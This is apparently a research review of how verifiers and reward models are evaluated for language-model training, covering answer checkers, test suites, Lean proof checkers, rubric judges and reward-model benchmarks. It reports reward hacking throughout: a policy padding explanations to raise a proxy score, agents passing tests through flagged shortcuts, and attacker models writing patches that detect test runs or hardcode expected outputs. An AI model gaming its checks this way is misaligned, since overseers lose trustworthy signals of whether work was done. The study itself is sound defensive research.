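# Evaluating reward models and verifiers for faithfulness, robustness and scalability against stronger policies

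## What verifiers and reward models do, and three things asked of them

A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores what an AI model produces. It may be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a second language model, or a person. A reward model is a verifier trained on examples, usually people's choices between pairs of outputs, to return a numerical score. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several outputs and to train a model to produce outputs that score well. The model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a policy assigns a probability to every possible output. Since training pushes the policy towards outputs that the verifier scores highly, the policy can learn to exploit or reproduce the verifier's flaws.

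For some years, the standard source of the score was a reward model fitted to human preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how, with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, a program that checks the solution replaced the reward model for mathematics and programming problems. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is appealing partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of sudoku, where finding a solution takes many attempts but confirming one is trivial.

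### The loop

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a round of training into four steps. The policy produces a group of outputs for one prompt. The verifier scores each of them. The training program then compares each score with the rest of the group, and finally it adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with above-average scores become more probable and the others less so. The comparison, in the widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is

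advantage of output *i* = (score of *i* − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + a small constant).

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the verifier gives 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each rejected one roughly −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The advantages depend only on the verifier's scores, not on whether the answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, observes that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

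Developers can also use scores without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N outputs and the user gets the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling fine-tuning combines selection with training. Developers keep the outputs that score above some threshold and train a model to imitate them.

These uses require different things from a verifier. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that a filter over a large pool of candidates mainly has to keep bad outputs out, and can discard some good ones. Reinforcement learning needs the verifier to rank outputs correctly and to spread its scores, because uniformly low scores leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from, even if they are accurate. The team compared several models as judges of whole code repositories. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best candidate for a task 67.3% of the time and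 DeepSeek V4 Pro only 54.5%, yet the repositories that passed a fixed score threshold with DeepSeek as the judge did slightly better on the original unit tests (an average of 0.611 against 0.595). The margin is small, but it gives some reason to doubt that "verifier quality" is a single quantity.

### What the output gets compared with

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare a response with, which helps show where each kind can go wrong.

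An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact text matching for one set of questions and, for mathematics, a program called Math-Verify that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. An equivalence test can accept "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", which exact matching might reject.

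A test suite runs a program on particular inputs and compares its behaviour with what the test-writer expected. The Qwen Team builds such suites from real bug fixes on GitHub, and keeps a suite only if the code fails it before the fix and passes it afterwards. This shows that the suite can distinguish those two versions, but not how it will judge versions that haven't been written yet.

A proof checker, such as the one in Lean, compares each step of a formal proof with the rules of a logic. If the proof passes, it proves the formal statement. But Gupta and Joshi note that the check doesn't show that the formal statement captures the intended problem.

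A model judge is a language model that receives the question and the response, often with a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a verdict. In the selective-prediction experiments, the judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model instructed to answer YES or NO. It did not receive the policy's reasoning, because that might have biased the verdict.

Most of these verifiers score a finished output, while a process reward model scores each step. The same underlying model can do both. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), one verifier chose among candidate actions at each step of an agent's task, and success on the TauBench benchmark rose from 48.7% to 55.7% as the number of candidates went from one to nine. The same verifier improved the result by 18.5% over the base model when used on finished solutions to problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

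A preference-trained reward model has no answer key. People choose the better of two outputs, developers fit a model to many such choices, and the model then scores new outputs using the patterns it learned. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on this kind of training, reserves such models for questions no program can settle, such as "is this response helpful?", and warns that a policy can find the flaws in a learned approximation.

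Finally, a person can compare the output with what they wanted. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, describes the human verdict as the label closest to the intended task. Human verdicts are expensive, so developers tend to use them as training data for cheaper verifiers.

Some methods use no outside standard. Some of these reward the answer that most of the policy's own samples agree on, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a majority vote cannot expose a mistake the samples share.

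### Proxy reward, true reward and the error rates

The proxy reward is the score the verifier gives. The true reward is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of what was wanted, so it depends on what the designer cares about. An answer checker that accepts a correct answer reached by a flawed argument makes an error if the designer cares about valid reasoning, but not if the designer cares only about the answer.

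In ordinary training, the developer sees the proxy reward but never the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where both are visible. A model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked an action by citing features of the situation, such as the user's role or the tool in question. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each case. The true reward is high when the model cites those features and leaves out the rest. The researchers trained the model on a proxy that checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so citing extra features never lowers the score. After 150 training steps, the proxy reward was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features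 when only three had decided the case. When the same model was trained on the true reward instead, it reached 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs.

This pattern, in which the proxy rises under optimisation while the true reward falls or stalls, is called reward hacking. In replications with different software and models, all ten runs ended below their exact-reward controls, seven by more than two standard errors, but the size of the loss did not replicate. The runs used small models on one narrow task.

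A verifier that only accepts or rejects can err in two ways. Its false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, a verifier with a 5% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate accepts 40 incorrect answers and rejects 10 correct ones.

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Total |
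|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 190 | 40 | 230 |
| Rejected | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Both error rates are 5%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 190 out of 230, or 83%. About one accepted answer in six is wrong, even though the verifier is 95% accurate, because incorrect answers outnumber correct ones four to one. Precision is lower on harder problems. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the same verifier would accept 19 of them along with 49 incorrect ones, and precision would drop to 28%.

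Youden's J, a statistic from 1950, does not depend on this mix. It equals one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate, so here it is 0.90 in both cases. If acceptance scores 1 and rejection 0, J is the difference between the average score of a correct answer, 0.95, and that of an incorrect one, 0.05. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 the verifier accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones. In the analysis of Rad and colleagues, whether training helps or harms depends on the sign of J.

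### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

Error rates don't measure how much verdicts cost to produce or show whether they will stay accurate once a policy starts training on them. The Qwen Team's framing covers both. Scalability is the precondition, and means that developers can produce the training signal cheaply at the scale required. Faithfulness is how much of the user's true intent the signal reflects. Robustness is how reliably the signal stays faithful across diverse and adversarial inputs and under the optimisation pressure of a strengthening policy.

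The team claims that most existing approaches have only two of the three properties. Unit tests are scalable and relatively robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a policy can exploit them as it gets stronger. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. The team adds that for coding agents, producing a plausible solution has become easier than reliably checking one, which reverses the old asymmetry.

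This is one team's framing, and the two-out-of-three claim is a generalisation from experience that nobody has measured as such. It is also a bit generous to tests. When the Qwen Team trained a model on test results alone, and then tried it on three benchmarks of real software bugs, 40.22% of attempts passed the tests cleanly on average and another 28.57% passed after behaviour that a monitor flagged as a shortcut. That is about four passes in ten with a flag attached. (A flag marks a suspect process, and some of the flagged patches may well work.)

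A deeper difficulty is that faithfulness and robustness overlap. According to one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a judge can be led to approve a response that consists of a single colon. The definitions allow us to call that judge either unfaithful or faithful but not robust, because robustness is faithfulness on a harder set of outputs. The team's own treatment of software tests shows the same overlap. It characterises faithfulness by the absence of false positives and false negatives, and then describes reward hacking as a special case of a false positive. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a verifier can do well on earlier outputs and badly on later ones. But the two properties are not independent scores that can be traded off freely.

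Wan and colleagues use only two properties, availability and credibility. Availability covers the resources a verdict takes, how early in a task it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much we can learn about the task from a high score, and it falls as a verifier becomes easier to game. Credibility therefore covers both faithfulness and robustness. Availability includes timing, which a measure of resources alone would miss, and timing matters because a robot may break something before a final verdict arrives. Across the four families of verifier in their survey, credibility falls as availability rises.

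### What "stronger" means

Talk of verifiers failing against "stronger" policies runs together at least three different things.

A policy may be stronger because it has been optimised more against the verifier. For example, the model that padded its explanations was the same model after 150 more training steps, with no new tools. This kind of strength can be measured in training steps, samples per prompt, or KL divergence, which is how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it started.

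A policy may instead be more capable from the start, even if it was never trained against the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that stronger generators produce errors that are harder for verifiers to identify. In one result that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator and 17% from a strong one, though nobody had trained either generator to fool it. Presumably the strong generator's errors look more like correct reasoning.

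A policy may also have more access to its surroundings, such as the internet, the project's history or the test files. In the Qwen Team's software tasks, agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.32% of attempts, but 72.34% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. Access can matter even when ability is modest. An agent with permission to edit the tests may be able to pass them without programming well, and even a very capable agent can't look up the answer without a network connection.

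### Is soundness a property of the verifier alone?

A verifier is sound if it rejects incorrect outputs, and complete if it can accept correct ones. Its false positive rate is an average over the incorrect outputs that a particular policy produces. The rate therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier, whereas soundness, as defined here, seems to depend only on the verifier.

Suppose that the 40 incorrect answers the verifier accepted all open with the same phrase, that any answer opening with it is accepted, and that the verifier rejects every other incorrect answer. The false positive rate is 5% only because this policy seldom uses the phrase when it is wrong. With a policy that always uses it, the same verifier would have a false positive rate of 100%. This is an exploitable false positive, a kind of wrongly accepted output that the policy can learn to produce on purpose.

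A verifier's measured accuracy can also fall when none of its verdicts are wrong. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks where success requires two conditions and the verifier checks only one. In their school-mathematics case, an answer must be correct and in the required format, and the verifier checks only the format. They measure accuracy as the probability that the verifier scores a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half. A perfect format checker always scores a success above a badly formatted failure, but gives a well-formatted failure the same score as a success. If *q* is the share of failures that are well formatted, its measured accuracy is therefore (1 − *q*) + *q*/2, or 1 − *q*/2. As training taught the policy to format its answers, *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96 and the perfect checker's measured accuracy fell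 from 0.922 to 0.519, close to chance. An auditor could have avoided this misleading drop by testing the checker on formatting alone, but would have needed some badly formatted answers, which the improved policy had nearly stopped writing.

Perhaps this shows only that the usual measurements depend on the policy, while soundness does not. A proof checker seems to support that reading, because an invalid proof is invalid whoever wrote it. But the checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement, and it assumes that the policy cannot tamper with the checker. The Qwen Team holds that no fixed reward function stays effective as policies grow more capable. If so, a claim of soundness would have to state which policies it applies to, and which of the three senses of strength defines that limit.

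## Measuring whether verdicts match what was intended

Suppose the answer to a problem is 1/3 and a policy writes 12/36. A checker that compares text will reject 12/36 even though it equals the 1/3 in the answer key, so the comparison is at fault. If the key wrongly lists 1/4 instead, even a flawless comparison will reject every correct answer. In both cases a correct answer scores 0, but a developer would have to fix the comparison in the first and the answer key in the second, and would need different evidence to notice each error.

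A specification is the written standard that a verifier applies, such as an answer key, test suite, formal statement or rubric. A specification error occurs when the standard omits or distorts what the designer wanted, and a verdict error occurs when the verifier misjudges an output under that standard. Gupta and Joshi draw this distinction for rubrics, where a better judge reduces only verdict errors, but it applies to other verifiers too. To measure verdict errors, an auditor holds the specification fixed and checks the verifier's verdicts on outputs whose correct verdict is already known. To measure specification errors, someone has to know what the designer intended and compare the specification with it.

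Knowledge of which responses are actually correct has to come from outside the training run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee reducing them without losing correct responses. This is not very surprising, since a wrongly accepted answer gets the same score as a correct one. A measured error rate is therefore only as reliable as the person or system that judged which responses were correct.

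### Answer checkers

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as the verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Gupta and Joshi's survey takes these figures from Cai, Wang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Rule-based checkers work better in mathematics than in general science. In another study in the survey, they recognised on average 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

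In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger audit. They had a small reasoning model answer each of roughly 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and kept the 226,000 responses whose final answer was properly marked but rejected by a common rule-based checker. They counted a rejection as a false negative only if two language models both judged that the answer matched the key, which happened for 87,000 responses (38.5%). The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and then in notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality.

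To check whether two models could supply the ground truth, the researchers read 200 of the 87,000 flagged answers themselves and found one mistake, so nearly all of the flagged answers are correct. The check did not cover correct answers that one of the models overlooked, so 38.5% is probably a bit low.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones, so it isn't a false negative rate either, although a diagram in Cai and colleagues presents it as one. We can roughly estimate the false negative rate from the same data. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses, of which the checker accepted at most about 774,000. If it accepted that many and all were correct, the 87,000 correct answers it rejected would be about 10% of 861,000 correct answers. The actual rate is likely higher, because some of the million responses had no marked answer and so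 weren't accepted either. Still, the 38.5% and the 10.4% from MATH-500 may well describe checkers of similar quality.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gets the truth by construction instead. Take a reference answer and rewrite it in a way that can't change its meaning, for instance by adding a full stop. If the checker rejects the rewrite, it has made a false negative, and nobody needs to adjudicate. A rewrite that does change the meaning tests for false positives in the same way. Xin applied 43 such rewrites to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and ran four checkers on the results. Two of the four were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings. (LaTeX, in the table, is the usual notation for typesetting mathematics.)

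| Checker | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of all equivalent rewrites | Accepted, of those it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Cascade: text, then number, then symbols | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of pairs, so a model's reported accuracy can depend on a setting that papers rarely mention. Most failures had trivial causes. With the LaTeX setting, 93% came from whitespace and punctuation, and an answer could pass on its own but fail with a full stop after it. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer that it parsed. All its failures were crashes or parsing errors, which need different fixes from wrong comparisons.

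The cascade also wrongly accepted 16.0% of answers that were off by one, which its average doesn't show. It accepted none of these below 10,000 and all of them from 10,000 upwards, because it tolerates a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, the difference between 10,000 and 10,001.

These percentages don't predict how often each checker will reject a correct answer in training, since policies don't produce the rewrites in equal proportions. The checkers also aren't tested on quite the same set of rewrites. Xin scores each one only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle, so the number of rewrites behind each percentage ranges from 22,953 to 31,266. Scoring them this way is reasonable because some cases have no right verdict until the designer decides what should count, such as whether an answer with units matches a key without them. Xin reports these cases separately as ambiguity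 in the specification.

Constructing test cases from an answer key cannot reveal errors in the key, because the method assumes the key is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are incorrect, and that 62% of a sample of database-query tasks had annotation errors.

Outside mathematics, it is also harder to list in advance all the ways to write the same answer. "Sodium chloride" and "NaCl" are equivalent, for example, but a program needs a rule to match them. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore had two annotators and a reviewer, all trained in the subjects, judge each of 3,989 responses to advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Their agreement scores were 0.88 to 0.92. Against these labels, the leading trained checker was 96.48% accurate in chemistry, 89.16% in biology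 and 89.07% overall, which implies about 79% in mathematics if the four subjects count about equally. The annotators marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but then stated a different final answer. A designer who cares more about the reasoning might have marked it correct.

### Test suites

Tests leave less room for verdict errors, since running a program usually settles whether it passes. Rajan (2026) found an exception in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, where one of the study's own scripts had applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and then run the tests without raising an error. But most problems with tests are in the specification, because tests check only some of the behaviour that the user wanted and sometimes check behaviour that nobody asked for.

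The quality judge in *The Verification Horizon* is meant to find such tasks before training. It is a language-model agent that can open the project's files, run commands and read the tests. It judges whether the instruction is clear enough to follow and whether the tests check what the instruction asks for. Its verdicts were compared with human labels on a set of tasks. The best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for clarity was 94.67. A different configuration had the best F1 for alignment between instruction and tests, 81.19, and scored 90.78 on clarity.

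Alignment is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from source code what the tests exercise, then compare that with the instruction. An unclear instruction is often easy to spot, since it may be only a few words long or refer to a private Slack discussion. A misaligned test can look normal yet require, for example, a spelling mistake from the original program's output. Showing the judge the reference fix raised its recall on alignment from 78.72% to 87.23%, but precision fell from 78.72% to 75.93%, so about a quarter of its positive labels were wrong. Even a judge with a perfect score could miss what the project's maintainers wanted, because it compares the tests with the instruction, and the instruction may leave that out.

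The Qwen Team also found that tasks its policy never solved contained a much larger share of poor tasks. A similar pattern probably affects OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. OpenAI found that the tests for at least 59.4% of the audited tasks reject correct solutions. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that these 138 tasks were the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed to solve. Flawed tests are one reason models fail, so they are probably more common in these tasks than in the rest. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which means at least 16% of the full benchmark is flawed, but 59.4% would be a poor estimate of the full share.

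According to Rajan, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of the same type, are broken. The benchmark's maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours on it and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks.

Rajan measures the opposite error, tests that accept wrong programs. A language model acts as an attacker. It gets the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and tries to write a patch that passes without solving the problem. Rajan runs the patch and then, if it passes, compares its behaviour with that of the reference fix on 6 to 12 further inputs. The comparison turned out to matter. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 28.6%, but on three of those tasks the passing patches were just the reference fix again. The corrected rate is 22.4%. (Gupta and Joshi's survey, which predates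 the correction, gives 28.5%.)

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the reference fix | Tasks where it differs on a case in the problem report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so a reported rate means little unless the reader knows which attacker produced it. The last row is closest to the situation of a policy in training, which doesn't normally see the reference fix. The right-hand column is the more cautious measure, because a patch that differs from the reference fix somewhere else may be a valid alternative. The sample was narrow, with 49 of the dataset's first 50 tasks, all from two projects.

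Some of the patches are plainly wrong. One disables the fix only when it detects that particular test functions are running, and another returns the literal text "memoryview". But these patches come from a model that was trying to cheat, so to see what happens when a model is only trying to pass, Rajan examined 873 attempts that other developers had used as training data because they passed their tests. In 19.4% of them, the program behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the problem report. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and other model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked the labels. In 15 of the cases judged harmless, the attempt followed the problem report more closely than the reference fix did, so the reference fixes are not fully reliable either.

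The method an auditor uses to confirm wrong passes can greatly change how many are found. On the benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan required a difference in behaviour on a stated requirement and the agreement of three model reviews, and confirmed 12 wrong passes out of 1,344 (0.9%). TestJack, an auditing system that writes new tests for requirements a patch might violate, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The models and attempts also differed, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. But Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem with MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. The original tests accepted 15.30% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of that 15.30% were wrong.

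Adding tests is therefore not a safe remedy by itself. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known bad patches, 61.9% of the tests that ran properly failed on the reference fix. Adding them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Even after professionals spent months repairing SWE-bench Pro, Rajan's attacker got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of those patches was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

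Attacks also miss flaws in graders. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan took the reference output, corrupted it in known ways and ran the task's grader on the result, much as Xin does with answers. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output, though the single-attempt attacks had not broken any of them. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to results whose locations were all "not a number".

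### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes closest to making no verdict errors. The weak point is translating the problem into a formal statement, which happens before Lean's kernel (the small program that checks the proof) runs.

A formal translation can look just like the textbook statement and mean something else. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. The formal version of one problem in the benchmark CombiBench assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period of a sequence, but Lean could trivially prove that a smaller number (presumably zero) was one. The assumptions contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a policy could have proved the formal statement without doing any combinatorics.

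Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, wrote programs to search for such faults in five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The programs look for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions, and operations such as division where the statement does not rule out a zero. They produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 come with mechanical proof of the fault, and the rest are warnings, some of which are false alarms.

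One statement can set off several warnings, and the audit covered 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, many of them copies of one another, so the 4,833 warnings do not mean that nearly half of the 10,318 problems are faulty. Half of the 398, or 199, seem to be of one type in one benchmark, ProverBench, where the file assumes something as an axiom, which a policy could cite instead of proving it.

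Programs of this kind can show that a statement is impossible or empty, but not that it matches what the author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on that second task, using 92 problems with known faults, labelled from community reports and corrected versions of the benchmarks. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. Both models did best when the formal statement used the wrong definition, and much worse on translation errors, which required judging whether the formal text kept the mathematical meaning. The Qwen Team's judge had the same difficulty with tests. Checking whether two descriptions mean the same thing still needs people.

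A faulty statement can raise or lower scores. If the translation drops a requirement, the problem becomes easier. Harmonic's prover Aristotle resolved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than the one he intended, which nobody had noticed until the trivial proof appeared. An error in the translation may also make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with proven faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Both kinds of fault can occur in one benchmark and partly cancel out, so a plausible average score is no evidence that the statements are right.

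Verdict errors can also occur in the software around the kernel, even if the kernel itself is sound. Before Lean version 4.20.0, a bug allowed one command to report success even when the kernel had not checked a theorem in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

### Rubrics

With rubrics, both kinds of error are common and hard to tell apart. The Qwen Team tested a rubric judge on 671 web-design tasks, each attempted by eight models. The judge saw the code and screenshots and used a checklist of about 26 items per task. Its ranking of the eight models was close to the human one, with a Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.810 when the judge was Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.905 when it was Qwen3.6-Max. Yet on 15,698 comparisons between two models' pages, it agreed with people only 34.2% to 41.4% of the time,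 and Qwen3.6-Max agreed with them less often than Qwen3.7-Plus did, despite its better overall ranking.

Both can be true partly because averaging hides a lot of error. Suppose people always prefer one model's page to another's, and the judge agrees with them on only 55% of tasks. If its errors are independent, a comparison over 671 tasks will still rank the two models correctly more than 99% of the time.

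But this can't be the full explanation, because 34% to 41% is worse than tossing a coin. A judge that was wrong more often than right would be expected to reverse the ranking. Ties are the likely cause. The team doesn't say beside these figures how ties were counted, and the choice makes a big difference. If people call 40% of the comparisons a tie and the judge never does, its agreement cannot exceed 60%, and a judge that is right on two thirds of the others will score 40%. Many ties from the judge would have a similar effect. The results offer weak evidence for this explanation. A stricter prompt spread the judge's scores out more, which should produce fewer ties, and agreement rose for both models, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. Without the number of ties, the percentages can't be converted into an error rate.

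The correlation gives some reason to use the judge for ranking models, although only eight were ranked. The Kendall correlations, which compare how the judge and people ordered each pair of models, were 0.714 and 0.786, so the judge agreed with people on 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs. These correlations don't show that the judge can tell which of two attempts at the same task is better, which training by group comparison requires and preference benchmarks try to measure. The agreement figure is relevant to that ability, but it is too ambiguous to show that the judge lacks it.

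Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that they match human verdicts than it seems. The two Qwen models disagreed on about one of the 28 pairs, while each disagreed with people on three or four. They evidently share some errors, which a developer would miss by checking one against the other.

Other studies measure verdict errors item by item. Gupta and Joshi describe one that compared a weak judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models. The judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria the panel considered unmet on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics. It wrongly rejected 6.8% and 4.4%, respectively, of the criteria the panel considered met. Another study tested 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, where 50% is guessing.

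None of these measurements would reveal something missing from the rubric. If the people who provide the labels use the same rubric as the judge, they'll overlook the same things, and agreement will be high. One way to check for omissions is to have judges compare responses without the rubric. In the study with the medical and science rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew during training under a weak medical judge, but not under a strong one. Yet judges without a rubric still preferred the original model's responses to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges' own preferences may also differ from what the designer wanted.

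## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the policy that gets trained

Ideally, developers would choose between reward models by training a policy on each and comparing the policies. This is far too expensive to do routinely, so they compare reward models on benchmarks and assume that a better score will mean a better policy. Several research groups have tested this assumption by also training policies. They found that benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-N selection fairly well, but those of reinforcement learning much less well.

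### How a benchmark scores a reward model

Each item in a typical benchmark has a prompt and two responses, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The reward model scores the two responses separately, and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher:

accuracy = (items where the chosen response scores higher) / (all items).

Guessing gives 50%. The format matches the way most reward models learn. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

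e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

This depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66, which is 0.18 higher than the correct one.

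### What successive benchmarks changed

Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that in such benchmarks the better response often came from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style.

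In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses to about four in five prompts. The rest are harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored model wrote the harmful response. GPT-4o then rewrote each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. RM-Bench pairs every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "normal" if the styles match, "easy" if the right response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" if the wrong response does.

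The leading reward model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard mathematics it scored 28.4%, which means that style outweighed correctness most of the time. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on hard comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it seems to have favored plain answers. Showing that a reward model ignores style therefore requires similar easy and hard scores as well as a high hard score.

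Most benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers later run on the trained policy, which can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. To avoid this, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses previously unreleased questions from real users for about 70% of its 1,865 prompts. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy on them.

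Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of this drop comes from the format, which requires a reward model to rank the right response above three wrong ones. A model that ranks it above any given wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, will rank it above all three only 73% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best score in 2025, at 84.1%, while the older Skywork model that had led RM-Bench scored 73.1%. The V2 model scored lowest, at 66.3%, on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

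Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because the designers decide how hard the pairs are. Malik and colleagues found that reward models spotted factual errors more easily when a model had inserted them on request than when they had arisen naturally. Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) limited *Agent-RewardBench*, a test of single steps in agents' tasks, to pairs that were moderately or very difficult for three small models. The best model scored 61.6%, but would have scored higher on an easier selection.

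More recent models also score well below 100% on a benchmark that tests individual taste. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write 2,830 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair meeting a particular user's criteria and the other violating them. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, with 72% to 76% accuracy in the three subject areas. GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 67% to 74%. But the judges saw neither the user's criteria nor the user's history, so it is unclear how they could have come close to 100%. The responses in each pair also differed in general quality. Human raters gave the chosen responses 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55, so a judge could beat chance on general quality alone.

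### Checking the benchmarks against trained policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built both a benchmark and a training experiment. The benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 pairs of responses that users of the website Chatbot Arena voted on. It also has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that programs marked as right or wrong.

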